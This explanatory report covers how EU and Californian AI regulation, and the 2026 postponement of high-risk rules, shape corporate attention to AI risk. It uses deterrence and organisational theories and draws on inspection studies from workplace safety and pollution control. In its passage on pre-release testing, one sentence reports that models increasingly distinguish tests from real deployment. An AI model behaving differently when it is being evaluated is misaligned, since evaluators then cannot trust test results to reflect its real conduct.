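# How regulatory pressure shifts corporate attention to AI risk, and what happens when deadlines relax

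## What do regulatory pressure and corporate attention to AI risk mean, and how can they be measured?

Regulatory pressure is the expectation that an outside authority will check a company's conduct and penalize failures. Corporate attention is the time that managers and boards give an issue, and outsiders can see traces of it in agendas, staffing, budgets and public filings. AI risk, as regulators mostly use the term, is the harm that artificial intelligence may do to people, such as when a recruitment tool screens out applicants by ethnicity or a chatbot helps an amateur attack a hospital's network. Researchers have studied for decades how pressure shifts attention in fields such as workplace safety and pollution control. The question is newer for AI because the European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on the subject, began to apply only in February 2025.

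In 2026, companies faced regulatory pressure and slack at the same time. Slack is a period in which authorities postpone, suspend or do not enforce a duty. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Six days earlier, an amending law had come into force, postponing the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that trains a language model and also sells software for ranking job applicants therefore faced more regulatory pressure over the model that summer and less over the software. It could continue compliance work on both, move staff from one to the other, or drop the postponed work.

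### The rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act covers companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and systems whose outputs people use in the EU. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace.

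The Act's high-risk rules cover AI systems in listed sensitive areas, including recruitment, credit, education, migration, and life and health insurance pricing. They also cover AI that works as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), providers of these systems must maintain processes for risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

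The general-purpose part covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Independent experts drafted the voluntary EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025. Providers that sign and follow the Code have a recognised way of showing that they meet these duties, while others must show compliance in another way.

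SB 53 is a California law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps*, 2026). The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

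The high-risk rules apply to many banks, insurers, employers and hospitals, while SB 53 and the heavier general-purpose duties apply to only a few laboratories. Evidence about how one group responds is therefore a poor guide to the other.

### Four parts of pressure

Regulatory pressure depends on at least four things: what the duty demands, when it starts to apply, the chance that anyone checks, and the size of the penalty. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed all four, increasing the pressure in some respects and reducing it in others.

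It postponed the date for high-risk systems but kept most of their requirements. In its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for an EU law, legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

The legislators kept the AI literacy duty in force but made it easier to meet. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Companies now have to take measures to support that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level.

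Companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models became more likely to be checked, even where their duties stayed the same, because the AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, gained inspection powers and sole competence over most of these systems. It is also common for a duty to have a deadline and a fine but nobody to check compliance, because the member state has not yet set up its authority.

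Penalties can also change on their own. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The July law extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized one. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum of €7 million instead of €35 million. From August 2025 to August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had to meet their duties in full, but the Commission had no power to fine them for a breach.

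In practice, the parts affect one another. Under the Act's grandfathering rule, high-risk systems already on the market when a duty starts to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a later date also means more exempt products. Comparing companies before and after July 2026 therefore measures the combined effect of a later date, a wider exemption, a softer literacy duty and a stronger inspector.

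### Four levels of response

A company's response can show in what it says, in what it spends, in what it does, and in whether harm falls.

What companies say is the easiest to count, because listed companies must by law publish a report every year in a fairly stable format. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. They pulled out every passage containing a term from a fixed list of AI words and used a language model to sort the passages into types. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The language model also graded how substantive the passages were. A statement that AI "may impact our business" counts as boilerplate because it could appear in any report, while a substantive passage names a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems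 or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained substantive disclosure of AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton treat the grades as approximate, but the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

Another reason to distrust the count is that risk factors warn investors about threats to the company, and mention harm to other people only where it might also hurt the company. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found that 43% of US annual filings for 2024 mentioned AI in their risk sections, up from 4% for 2020. They also read the AI passages of 50 companies by hand, and found an average of 11 sentences per filing on legal risks from AI and five on risks to society. One typical legal risk was the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. This makes it harder to use such mentions as evidence that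 regulation works, because a new AI law gives companies a new risk to disclose, and the count can rise even if nobody in the company thinks about the people its systems affect.

Definitions and cut-off dates also affect the figures. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, reported that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI risks in filings up to mid-August 2025. Its later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the share at 83% for the same year, using data as of December. Fortune (2025) noted that the group's definition of AI includes robotics and automation.

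Spending is harder to measure because few companies publish what they pay for AI governance, the staff and procedures that keep a company's AI within the law and its own policies. Researchers use surveys instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 and 48% of respondents named budget constraints as an obstacle to responsible AI work. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Organisations that care about the subject are probably overrepresented in such a survey. Even among these respondents, the most common difficulty in reporting on the work was a lack of tangible metrics, named by 61%.

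Board time is scarce, so board oversight is another measure of corporate attention. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the proxy adviser ISS reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found 245, about 8%, that disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. Some boards surely discuss AI without saying so in their filings, but the gap between this 8% and the 43% of companies that mention AI risk suggests that many companies disclosed the risk before they made anyone at the top responsible for it.

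Companies' actions show their attention to AI risk more directly, and a natural measure is the testing they do before releasing a system. Stanford HAI compared seven prominent models on nine public benchmarks for safety and responsibility, such as resistance to harmful requests. Most of the entries were blank, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Nearly all the same developers published scores for mathematics and coding. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also test in private, so a blank may mean that a test was run but not published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment.

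Outside the laboratories, the same measure reveals symbolic compliance: adopting policies, roles and documents that satisfy a rule without changing practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. The few studies that looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination law already applied, found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Researchers who surveyed these organisations about their policies would have counted them as compliant.

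AI rules are meant to prevent harm, but data on harm is poor. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Its editors rely on submissions and press coverage, which favours English-language stories that attract attention, and the total doesn't account for the fact that more people used AI in 2025, for more things. Companies' own accounts are mixed. In the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The IAPP notes that in the same survey, more organisations than a year earlier credited their AI policies with reducing incidents. Annual reports don't help measure harm either. Jaworski and Sutton's software flagged past harm in seven of their 9,821 reports, and a manual check found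 that only four described an incident AI had actually caused.

### Why cause is hard to show

Even if all these measures had risen together after the AI Act came into force, it would be unclear how much the Act contributed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and over the next three years models became far more capable, the public grew more worried, and customers began to ask suppliers how their AI worked. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners seeking support for responsible AI work appeal to reputation and customer demand as well as to present and future regulation. Some also cite regulatory risk because it persuades management, so a budget request that mentions regulation may have been made for other reasons.

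The timing of disclosure fits the common-cause explanation. In the UK, mentions of AI risk tripled between the reports of 2023 and those of 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT. The US count grew sevenfold from 2022 to 2024 without any comprehensive federal AI law. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a surge from 2023 among large European companies too. Such similar growth under three legal systems is what one would expect if the technology were driving the numbers. However, the AI Act also binds American and British companies that sell into Europe, so neither country is a clean example of disclosure without the Act.

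Comparing companies under stricter and looser rules within one country does not isolate the effect of regulation either. Companies on AIM, London's junior stock market, are not subject to the Main Market's listing rules and governance code. Only 6.4% of 2025 reports on AIM mentioned AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the Main Market. The stricter rules may well contribute to this gap, but AIM companies are also smaller and have fewer people to write such reports.

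A better design tracks the same companies before and after a change and compares them with companies the change did not affect. The postponement of the high-risk rules offers a chance to do this. In an invented example, companies with postponed duties go from 10 people testing AI systems to 11, while companies whose duties took effect on time go from 10 to 14. The effect of the delay is (11 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −3, or three fewer testers per company. Looking only at the first group would miss this effect, because its testing staff grew.

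That answer holds only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the postponement, and sellers of hiring software and makers of chatbots may not have. Companies could also see the delay coming and may have slowed down early, which would distort the "before" measurements. Many large companies also belong to both groups. If one of them moves a tester from postponed work to urgent work, one group loses a tester and the other gains one, so the estimated effect grows by two although the company employs as many testers as before.

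Random inspection avoids most of these problems. If an authority chooses companies by lottery, the inspected and uninspected companies will on average have the same size, customers and worries about AI, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the inspection. Researchers have been able to study random inspections in workplace safety. They have had little chance to do so for AI, because the AI Office has held its inspection powers only since July 2026. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews and two ran a controlled experiment.

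## Why would a deadline change what a company works on?

Economists and sociologists have offered at least five explanations for why an outside deadline changes what a company works on. Each points to a different cause: the expected fine, the agenda of a meeting, the threat of a stricter law, the wish to look respectable, or the skills that staff have already built up. All five can account for a burst of activity before the date, so watching companies prepare does little to show which ones are right. They lead to different predictions about what companies will do if legislators move the date or inspectors stop checking.

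### Deterrence

The simplest explanation is that a company weighs the cost of complying against the risk of a fine. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. Applied to a company, his argument implies that it will comply if p × F is greater than C, where p is the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine and C the cost of complying.

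A hypothetical company sells software for ranking job applicants. Complying with a new rule would cost it €2 million, and the fine for ignoring the rule is €15 million. Complying is cheaper on average if the chance of a fine is above 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%.

Now suppose that legislators postpone the rule by 16 months, as the EU did for recruitment software. If the company still spends the money today, it avoids a fine that is 16 months away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, €1 due in 16 months is worth about €0.88 today, so the fine is worth €13.2 million and the threshold rises to 15%. If the company also sees a 30% chance that legislators will drop the rule altogether, the value of the fine falls to about €9.2 million and the threshold rises to 22%.

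The company doesn't have to decide today, although those thresholds assume it does. If it needs 12 months to prepare, it can start 16 months later than planned and still be ready on the new date. The cost and the possible fine then come 16 months later, so the threshold returns to what it was before the delay.

Waiting makes sense even for a company that fully intends to comply. Spending the €2 million 16 months later lowers its cost to €1.76 million in today's money. If the company learns in the meantime whether the rule will survive, it also has a 30% chance of never paying, which lowers the expected cost to €1.23 million. Under deterrence theory, even companies that think a fine very likely would therefore be expected to pause work and restart about a year before the new date. A second postponement would delay the restart again.

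A new inspectorate would find it hard to create a 13% chance of a fine. If it inspects one company in 20 each year, and half of the inspections end in the full fine, the chance is 2.5% a year. A company that ignored the rule would have to stay on the market for about six years before its total risk passed 13%. But managers act on the chance they believe in. Economists used differences in such beliefs to study websites' outside vendors under the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Companies may also avoid the duty under the EU's grandfathering rule for AI by launching a product before the new date.

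Whether a bigger fine can make up for fewer inspections depends on the company's attitude to risk. A company that cares only about its average profit should react the same way to a 10% chance of losing €15 million and a 15% chance of losing €10 million. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a rise in the punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and that people who like risk do the opposite. He also explained that governments are tempted to catch fewer offenders and punish them more harshly because this saves money on police, judges and juries.

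Raising a fine beyond what a company can lose adds no further deterrence. A start-up with €1 million in assets can lose at most €1 million, so spending €2 million on compliance to avoid a €15 million fine would never save it money.

### Attention

The formula assumes that someone at the company does the calculation. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) built on the economist Herbert Simon's earlier observation that managers can deal with only a few matters at a time. Ocasio argued that what a company does depends on what its decision-makers attend to, and that this depends on the situation they are in. The company's own rules, positions and meetings, he argued, shape that situation.

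Ocasio's example is a committee meeting. Its place, length and agenda affect which problems come up and how long people spend on them, so a meeting at a factory tends to focus on production. He also lists response deadlines among the features that steer attention. A legal deadline puts a subject on the company's calendar and usually means that someone has to report on it. That may matter more than the fine, which a board might never discuss.

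Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues as evidence that situations influence behaviour. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and even less when a single piece of litter lay in an otherwise clean place, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. The penalties for littering had not changed. However, these experiments show only that a reminder can change what an individual does in the next few minutes, which is very different from changing a corporate budget.

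The attention view and deterrence differ on when a company resumes work after a deadline is postponed. Under deterrence, the company will count back 12 months from the new date and begin then. Under the attention view, it may drop the subject as soon as the date moves, because something more urgent replaces it on the agenda and nobody is responsible for bringing it back. It would then start late and in a hurry, even though starting on time would have been in its interest.

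Attention can also outlast the pressure that attracted it. A board that has set up a risk committee with its own meetings will keep hearing about AI until someone abolishes the committee. Ocasio distinguishes tasks that need concentration from tasks that have become automatic, like changing gear for an experienced driver. If engineers run a discrimination test out of habit before every release, the test no longer depends on whether a director remembers the law.

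The attention view predicts that companies which gave AI risk a regular meeting or a fixed step in product development will keep working on it during a delay better than companies that set up a temporary project. But Ocasio calls his model a set of constructs and mechanisms, not a full theory, and it doesn't specify how long attention lasts once the deadline is gone, so it could fit almost any outcome afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to record how each company had organised the work before the delay.

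### Pre-emption

Companies sometimes act before any law exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains this as a way to prevent the law. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby the government, which sets a rule. If companies cut enough pollution at the start, consumers may decide that lobbying isn't worth the effort.

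Companies are most likely to act voluntarily when a law is possible but not certain. If consumers find it very hard to organise, they will never campaign for a law, and voluntary cuts waste money. If organising is very easy, companies would have to make such large cuts to prevent a campaign that they may not try.

If companies behave well to head off regulation, they should respond differently to a postponed rule than to a repealed one. They lose this motive when legislators repeal a rule that is unlikely to be revived, but a postponement that leaves the rule's future open gives them a reason to behave well in public, since doing so might persuade legislators to make the delay permanent. Deterrence predicts that companies would pause their efforts in both cases.

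Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released between 1987 and 1992. No regulation limited these chemicals, yet releases fell by 40%. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to conservation groups. Heavy pollution may drive people to join such groups, so they first estimated membership from other characteristics of the state. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases.

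Still, people in those states may also have been pickier customers or more willing to sue, which would reduce pollution without any threat of a new law. The federal government also began requiring companies to disclose their releases in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues interpret disclosure as increasing the threat of regulation, but embarrassment alone could have had some effect.

Their model also assumes that voluntary measures are binding, for example because a company has built cleaner equipment into its factory. If the threat of regulation fades, the company stops adding measures but keeps the ones it has. Much of what AI companies have promised is easier to reverse. A frontier developer can rewrite its safety framework, so the theory of pre-emption predicts that such promises will weaken faster than pollution controls did.

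Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when companies pre-empt regulation, consumers end up better off than they would have after a lobbying fight, because they could still choose to fight if companies offered too little. This assumes that consumers judge the offer well. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

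A company may also act voluntarily to avoid attention from existing regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) note that voluntary pollution cuts may lead to fewer inspections and enforcement actions. That motive weakens when inspectors stop coming, even if the law is still in force. They also mention that a company may want tighter standards because they raise its rivals' costs. A company that has already paid to comply with an AI rule might, for the same reason, lobby against postponing it.

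### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation for symbolic compliance. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and that having them brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. These structures often fit badly with how the work gets done, so organisations keep the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. The structure exists on paper and in job titles, while daily work goes on as before.

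An AI ethics board that never sees a product before its release would be an example of decoupling. So would the formal fairness testing that Deng and colleagues described, which experts rarely carried out. Decoupling needn't involve bad faith, since the people who write the policy may believe that others are following it, and nobody has the task of checking.

Decoupling can also be the cheapest option under the deterrence formula. Suppose the invented recruitment company faces a 20% chance of the €15 million fine. Its expected fine is €3 million, so full compliance at €2 million is worth the money. Then its lawyers find that a €100,000 policy document would satisfy most inspectors and cut the chance to 5%, which lowers the expected fine to €750,000. Spending another €2 million to remove the remaining risk would cost more than it saves, so the company buys only the document.

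In that case a postponement changes very little, because the company had hardly altered its practice. Keeping the document takes almost no effort, and removing it might even attract questions. A steady count of AI policies during a delay could therefore include both companies that kept working and companies that never started. *Institutionalized Organizations* gives a reason to ask about products instead, such as whether a test ever delayed a release or led a company to remove a feature.

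### Capability building

Preparing for a deadline can leave a company with staff, software and records that remain after the pressure has gone. The deterrence calculation partly explains why, once it includes running costs. Suppose the €2 million pays for setting up tests and data records, and keeping them going costs another €300,000 a year. If the company has already finished when legislators announce a 16-month delay, shutting the work down would save €400,000. But the company would probably have to rebuild, and with a 30% chance that the rule disappears, the expected cost of rebuilding is the same €1.23 million as before. Keeping the team is therefore cheaper, even for a company that doesn't care about AI risk.

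In the stronger version of the argument, the work turns out to be useful. Tests find faults that would have annoyed customers, and the data records make the next product quicker to build. Benefits had to reach €2 million to justify building the team, but need to reach only €300,000 a year to justify keeping it. A company that would never have hired testers without the rule might therefore keep them even after a full repeal.

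Fast technical change weakens this argument. If the company will have replaced its model by the new deadline and must rewrite its tests, it loses less by shutting the project down, because it would have had to redo much of the work anyway. Staff can also leave or move to a project with a nearer deadline.

On either version, though, a delay should affect companies differently depending on how far they have prepared. Those that have finished mostly continue and those that haven't begun mostly wait, a difference that an average over all companies would hide. The timing of the announcement therefore matters a good deal. A delay announced two years before the deadline reaches most companies before they have built anything, while one announced in the final weeks comes too late to save the prepared ones much money.

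### Two models with a developer and a downstream company

The discussion so far has assumed that a company decides alone. But many AI products involve two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for a purpose such as hiring. A rule for one can change how much safety work the other does. Two recent papers analyse this effect mathematically. Both treat safety as a quantity that companies can raise by spending money, and assume that companies maximise profit and that enforcement works. They compare outcomes with and without a rule, but neither includes a deadline.

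In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one developer that sells several competing companies access to its AI. In the paper's example, the companies are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, which helps every agency, and then negotiates an access fee with each one. Each agency decides whether to add its own safety training, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

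In the model, an agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β. N is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b reflects how expensive errors are, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The developer's data counts for less than the agency's own because it is less specific to the agency's work. Each extra piece of data helps less than the one before, so each agency has a target N, beyond which more data isn't worth its price. If the developer supplies part of the target, the agency buys the rest.

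A legal minimum below that target changes nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and the target is 100. A minimum of 80 has no effect, because the agencies would have gone to 100 anyway, but a minimum of 150 raises the total to 150. If legislators then postponed the rule, agencies training their next chatbot would go back to 100, not to zero. Raising the fines for accidents increases b, which moves the target itself. With β at 1, the target grows with the square root of b, so making errors four times as expensive doubles the target to 200.

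Without regulation, the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what an agency gains from a better chatbot comes from taking its rivals' customers, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety training, but they negotiate separately and don't end up doing so. A moderate minimum safety requirement for the developer can therefore raise the industry's profit, although a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

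Tsoy's model simplifies by assuming that the downstream companies are all alike, that the AI doesn't allow any of them to push the others out of the market, and that the developer pays nothing directly when accidents happen, although an extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, so it is a poor guide to the dangers that safety frameworks address.

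In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result with a model of one developer and one downstream company. The two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the product to some level of safety, and the downstream company can raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, which assumes that customers pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes.

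If the developer and the downstream company split the revenue evenly, every constant in the model equals 1, and there is no rule, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the downstream company then raises it to 0.50. Each receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires only the downstream company to reach 0.49. Although the pair already reaches 0.50, the rule lets the developer stop working on safety, because the law obliges its partner to make up the difference. The downstream company must then raise safety from 0 to 0.49, which costs 0.2401 and earns it 0.245. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in business and complies. The developer earns 0.245 without doing any safety work, and final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

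The loss can be larger than that. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 gives the developer a reason to stop, and final safety falls to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue in which neither company takes everything, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

Rules for both companies have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the downstream company must raise it to 1. Each company then improves safety by 0.5, receives 0.5, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25. Without any rule, each kept 0.1875, and safety was half as high.

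The two companies couldn't have managed this with a promise. Once the developer has brought the product to 0.5, the downstream company does better by stopping at 0.75, where it keeps 0.3125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't go to 0.5 in the first place. The law works as a commitment device, binding each company to a promise that the other can rely on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

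If legislators keep the developer's minimum and postpone the downstream company's, the same formulas give a safety level of 0.75, down from 1 with both minimums but still above the 0.50 without any rule. The developer keeps only 0.125, less than it would with no rule, and has reason to lobby for both minimums or neither. The EU's 2026 changes resemble this case only loosely, because the duties that stayed in force for general-purpose models have little to do with how well a model screens job applicants.

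Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and leaving out competition between downstream companies. The result seems to depend heavily on what the downstream company does when the developer neglects safety. In Tsoy's model, it makes up the shortfall to reach its target without being required to, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to neglect safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it adds the same amount whatever it receives (0.25 in the example) and does more only when a legal minimum requires it. Researchers could test which model is more accurate by checking whether companies that build on a less safe AI model do more testing of their own.

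### What each explanation predicts for a postponed deadline

All five explanations can be true of the same company. For example, its lawyers may calculate the costs and benefits of complying while its board forgets the subject. The predictions below follow from these explanations and apply to a delay that leaves the rule's future open.

| Explanation | A company that has not started | A company that has already prepared |
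|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Waits, then starts just in time for the new date | Keeps its controls if rebuilding them would cost more than running them |
| Attention | Drops the subject and restarts late | Continues if the work has a regular meeting or is routine; otherwise drifts |
| Pre-emption | Takes visible voluntary steps while a strict law is still possible | Keeps its promises while the threat lasts, then weakens those it can easily reverse |
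| Decoupling | Adopts a policy if others do, and works as before | Keeps its documents, and works as before |
| Capability building | Builds nothing, so has nothing to keep | Continues, perhaps even after a repeal |

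## Does enforcement change company conduct in other industries, and does the change last after inspectors leave?

Inspections change how companies behave in workplace safety and pollution control, the two fields where researchers have the best measurements. The change lasted for years in some cases and only weeks or months in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how much it costs a company to maintain the better conduct and who still monitors it after the inspectors leave.

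### Inspections by lottery

A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading because inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, and those workplaces are more dangerous than average to begin with. Injury rates also tend to fall back after a sudden spike whether or not anyone visits, which makes an inspection right after the spike look effective.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspection targets in dangerous industries at random from 1996 to 2006, which let researchers avoid both problems. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not picked. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress under the same title, reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26%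 lower injury costs than the others. There was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

Recorded injuries can go up after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer, because inspectors often find that the injury logs companies must keep are incomplete and tell them to fix them. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few big plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The California study used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection gives companies no new reason to record claims differently.

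The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their sales data, though, are consistent with anything from an 8.4% drop to an 8.8% rise.

The comparison is also not fully randomized. The researchers knew which firms were drawn for inspection but not which others had been in the draw, so they matched each inspected firm with one of similar size in the same industry and region. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate for this reason. It added that injuries at the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that at least part of the effect is real.

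A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined federal inspections assigned at random. Each year, OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in hazardous industries. According to the paper's appendix, when a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect and software chose which ones at random. Nobody told a workplace it was on the list until an inspector arrived. The researchers found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

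The analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance found a weaker result. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the following three years. The reduction was 4% for those actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

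Part of the gap between 4% and 9% probably comes from workplaces that were not picked in the random draw but were inspected anyway. Arnold Ventures puts their share at 24% within three years. The 4% figure is not corrected for them, so it understates the effect of an inspection. The longer period may also explain some of the gap. A sensible reading of the federal trial is that an inspection prevents between 4% and 9% of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace over several years. That is a modest effect, but an inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400.

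### One press release and many neighbours

Both studies measure how an inspection affects the inspected workplace. They leave out companies that become more careful because they hear about someone else's inspection, and this group could be far larger. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, which covered less than 1% of the workplaces under their rules.

In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the fines from an inspection passed a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Workplaces fined just below the cutoff had broken the rules about as badly as those fined just above it, but they were much less likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA never announced the cutoff publicly, so companies had little chance to argue their fines down to just below it.

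Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured how publicity about one workplace affected others, and found that they broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. The paper's 2017 draft looked at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. After a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at these workplaces, a drop of 73% (Johnson, 2017). An earlier study that he cites found that inspecting a workplace cut violations at its own later inspections by 28 to 48%.

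The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release, while the draft had said "at least 40". The estimate depends on its assumptions, so the safer conclusion is that publicity took far fewer resources than inspections to get the same improvement.

The reason for the effect is more interesting for AI than its exact size. Johnson found that neighbouring workplaces improved only in areas where labour unions were strong, and that this was true even of workplaces without a union. If managers had just become more afraid of OSHA, union strength should have mattered less. He concludes that employers improved safety to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use the news to demand better conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and of local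 news might weaken the effect.

### China's one-month inspections

The clearest case of rebound comes from China. Between December 2015 and late 2017, the central government sent inspection teams to all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland in five rounds. Each team stayed four or five weeks. Over the two years, the authorities punished more than 29,000 companies, fined them 1.4 billion yuan (about $224 million) and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

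Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied how this affected sulphur dioxide near 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. Sulphur dioxide doesn't stay in the air for long, so a monitor near a plant gives a fair picture of the plant's emissions that week.

Inspectors reached the cities in separate rounds, so the two researchers could use plants in cities outside the current round to estimate what would have happened without inspectors. They subtracted the change near these plants from the change near the inspected ones, as in the earlier example of AI testers. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" refers to the different inspection dates.

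The design fails if the government sent teams first to cities where pollution was about to change anyway. Karplus and Wu argue this is unlikely because the government inspected every province regardless of its record and kept the schedule secret until shortly before each visit. The researchers counted each inspection as starting six weeks before the inspectors arrived, in case news of the visit leaked. They also gave more weight to comparison plants that resembled the inspected ones in age, ownership and earlier pollution.

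Sulphur dioxide fell by about a quarter during the inspections, but the reduction had disappeared by 24 to 36 weeks after the inspectors left. The two researchers later published wider and somewhat less pessimistic estimates. Levels were 25 to 52% lower during an inspection than in cities still awaiting one, and on average 54 to 62% of that reduction was lost afterwards.

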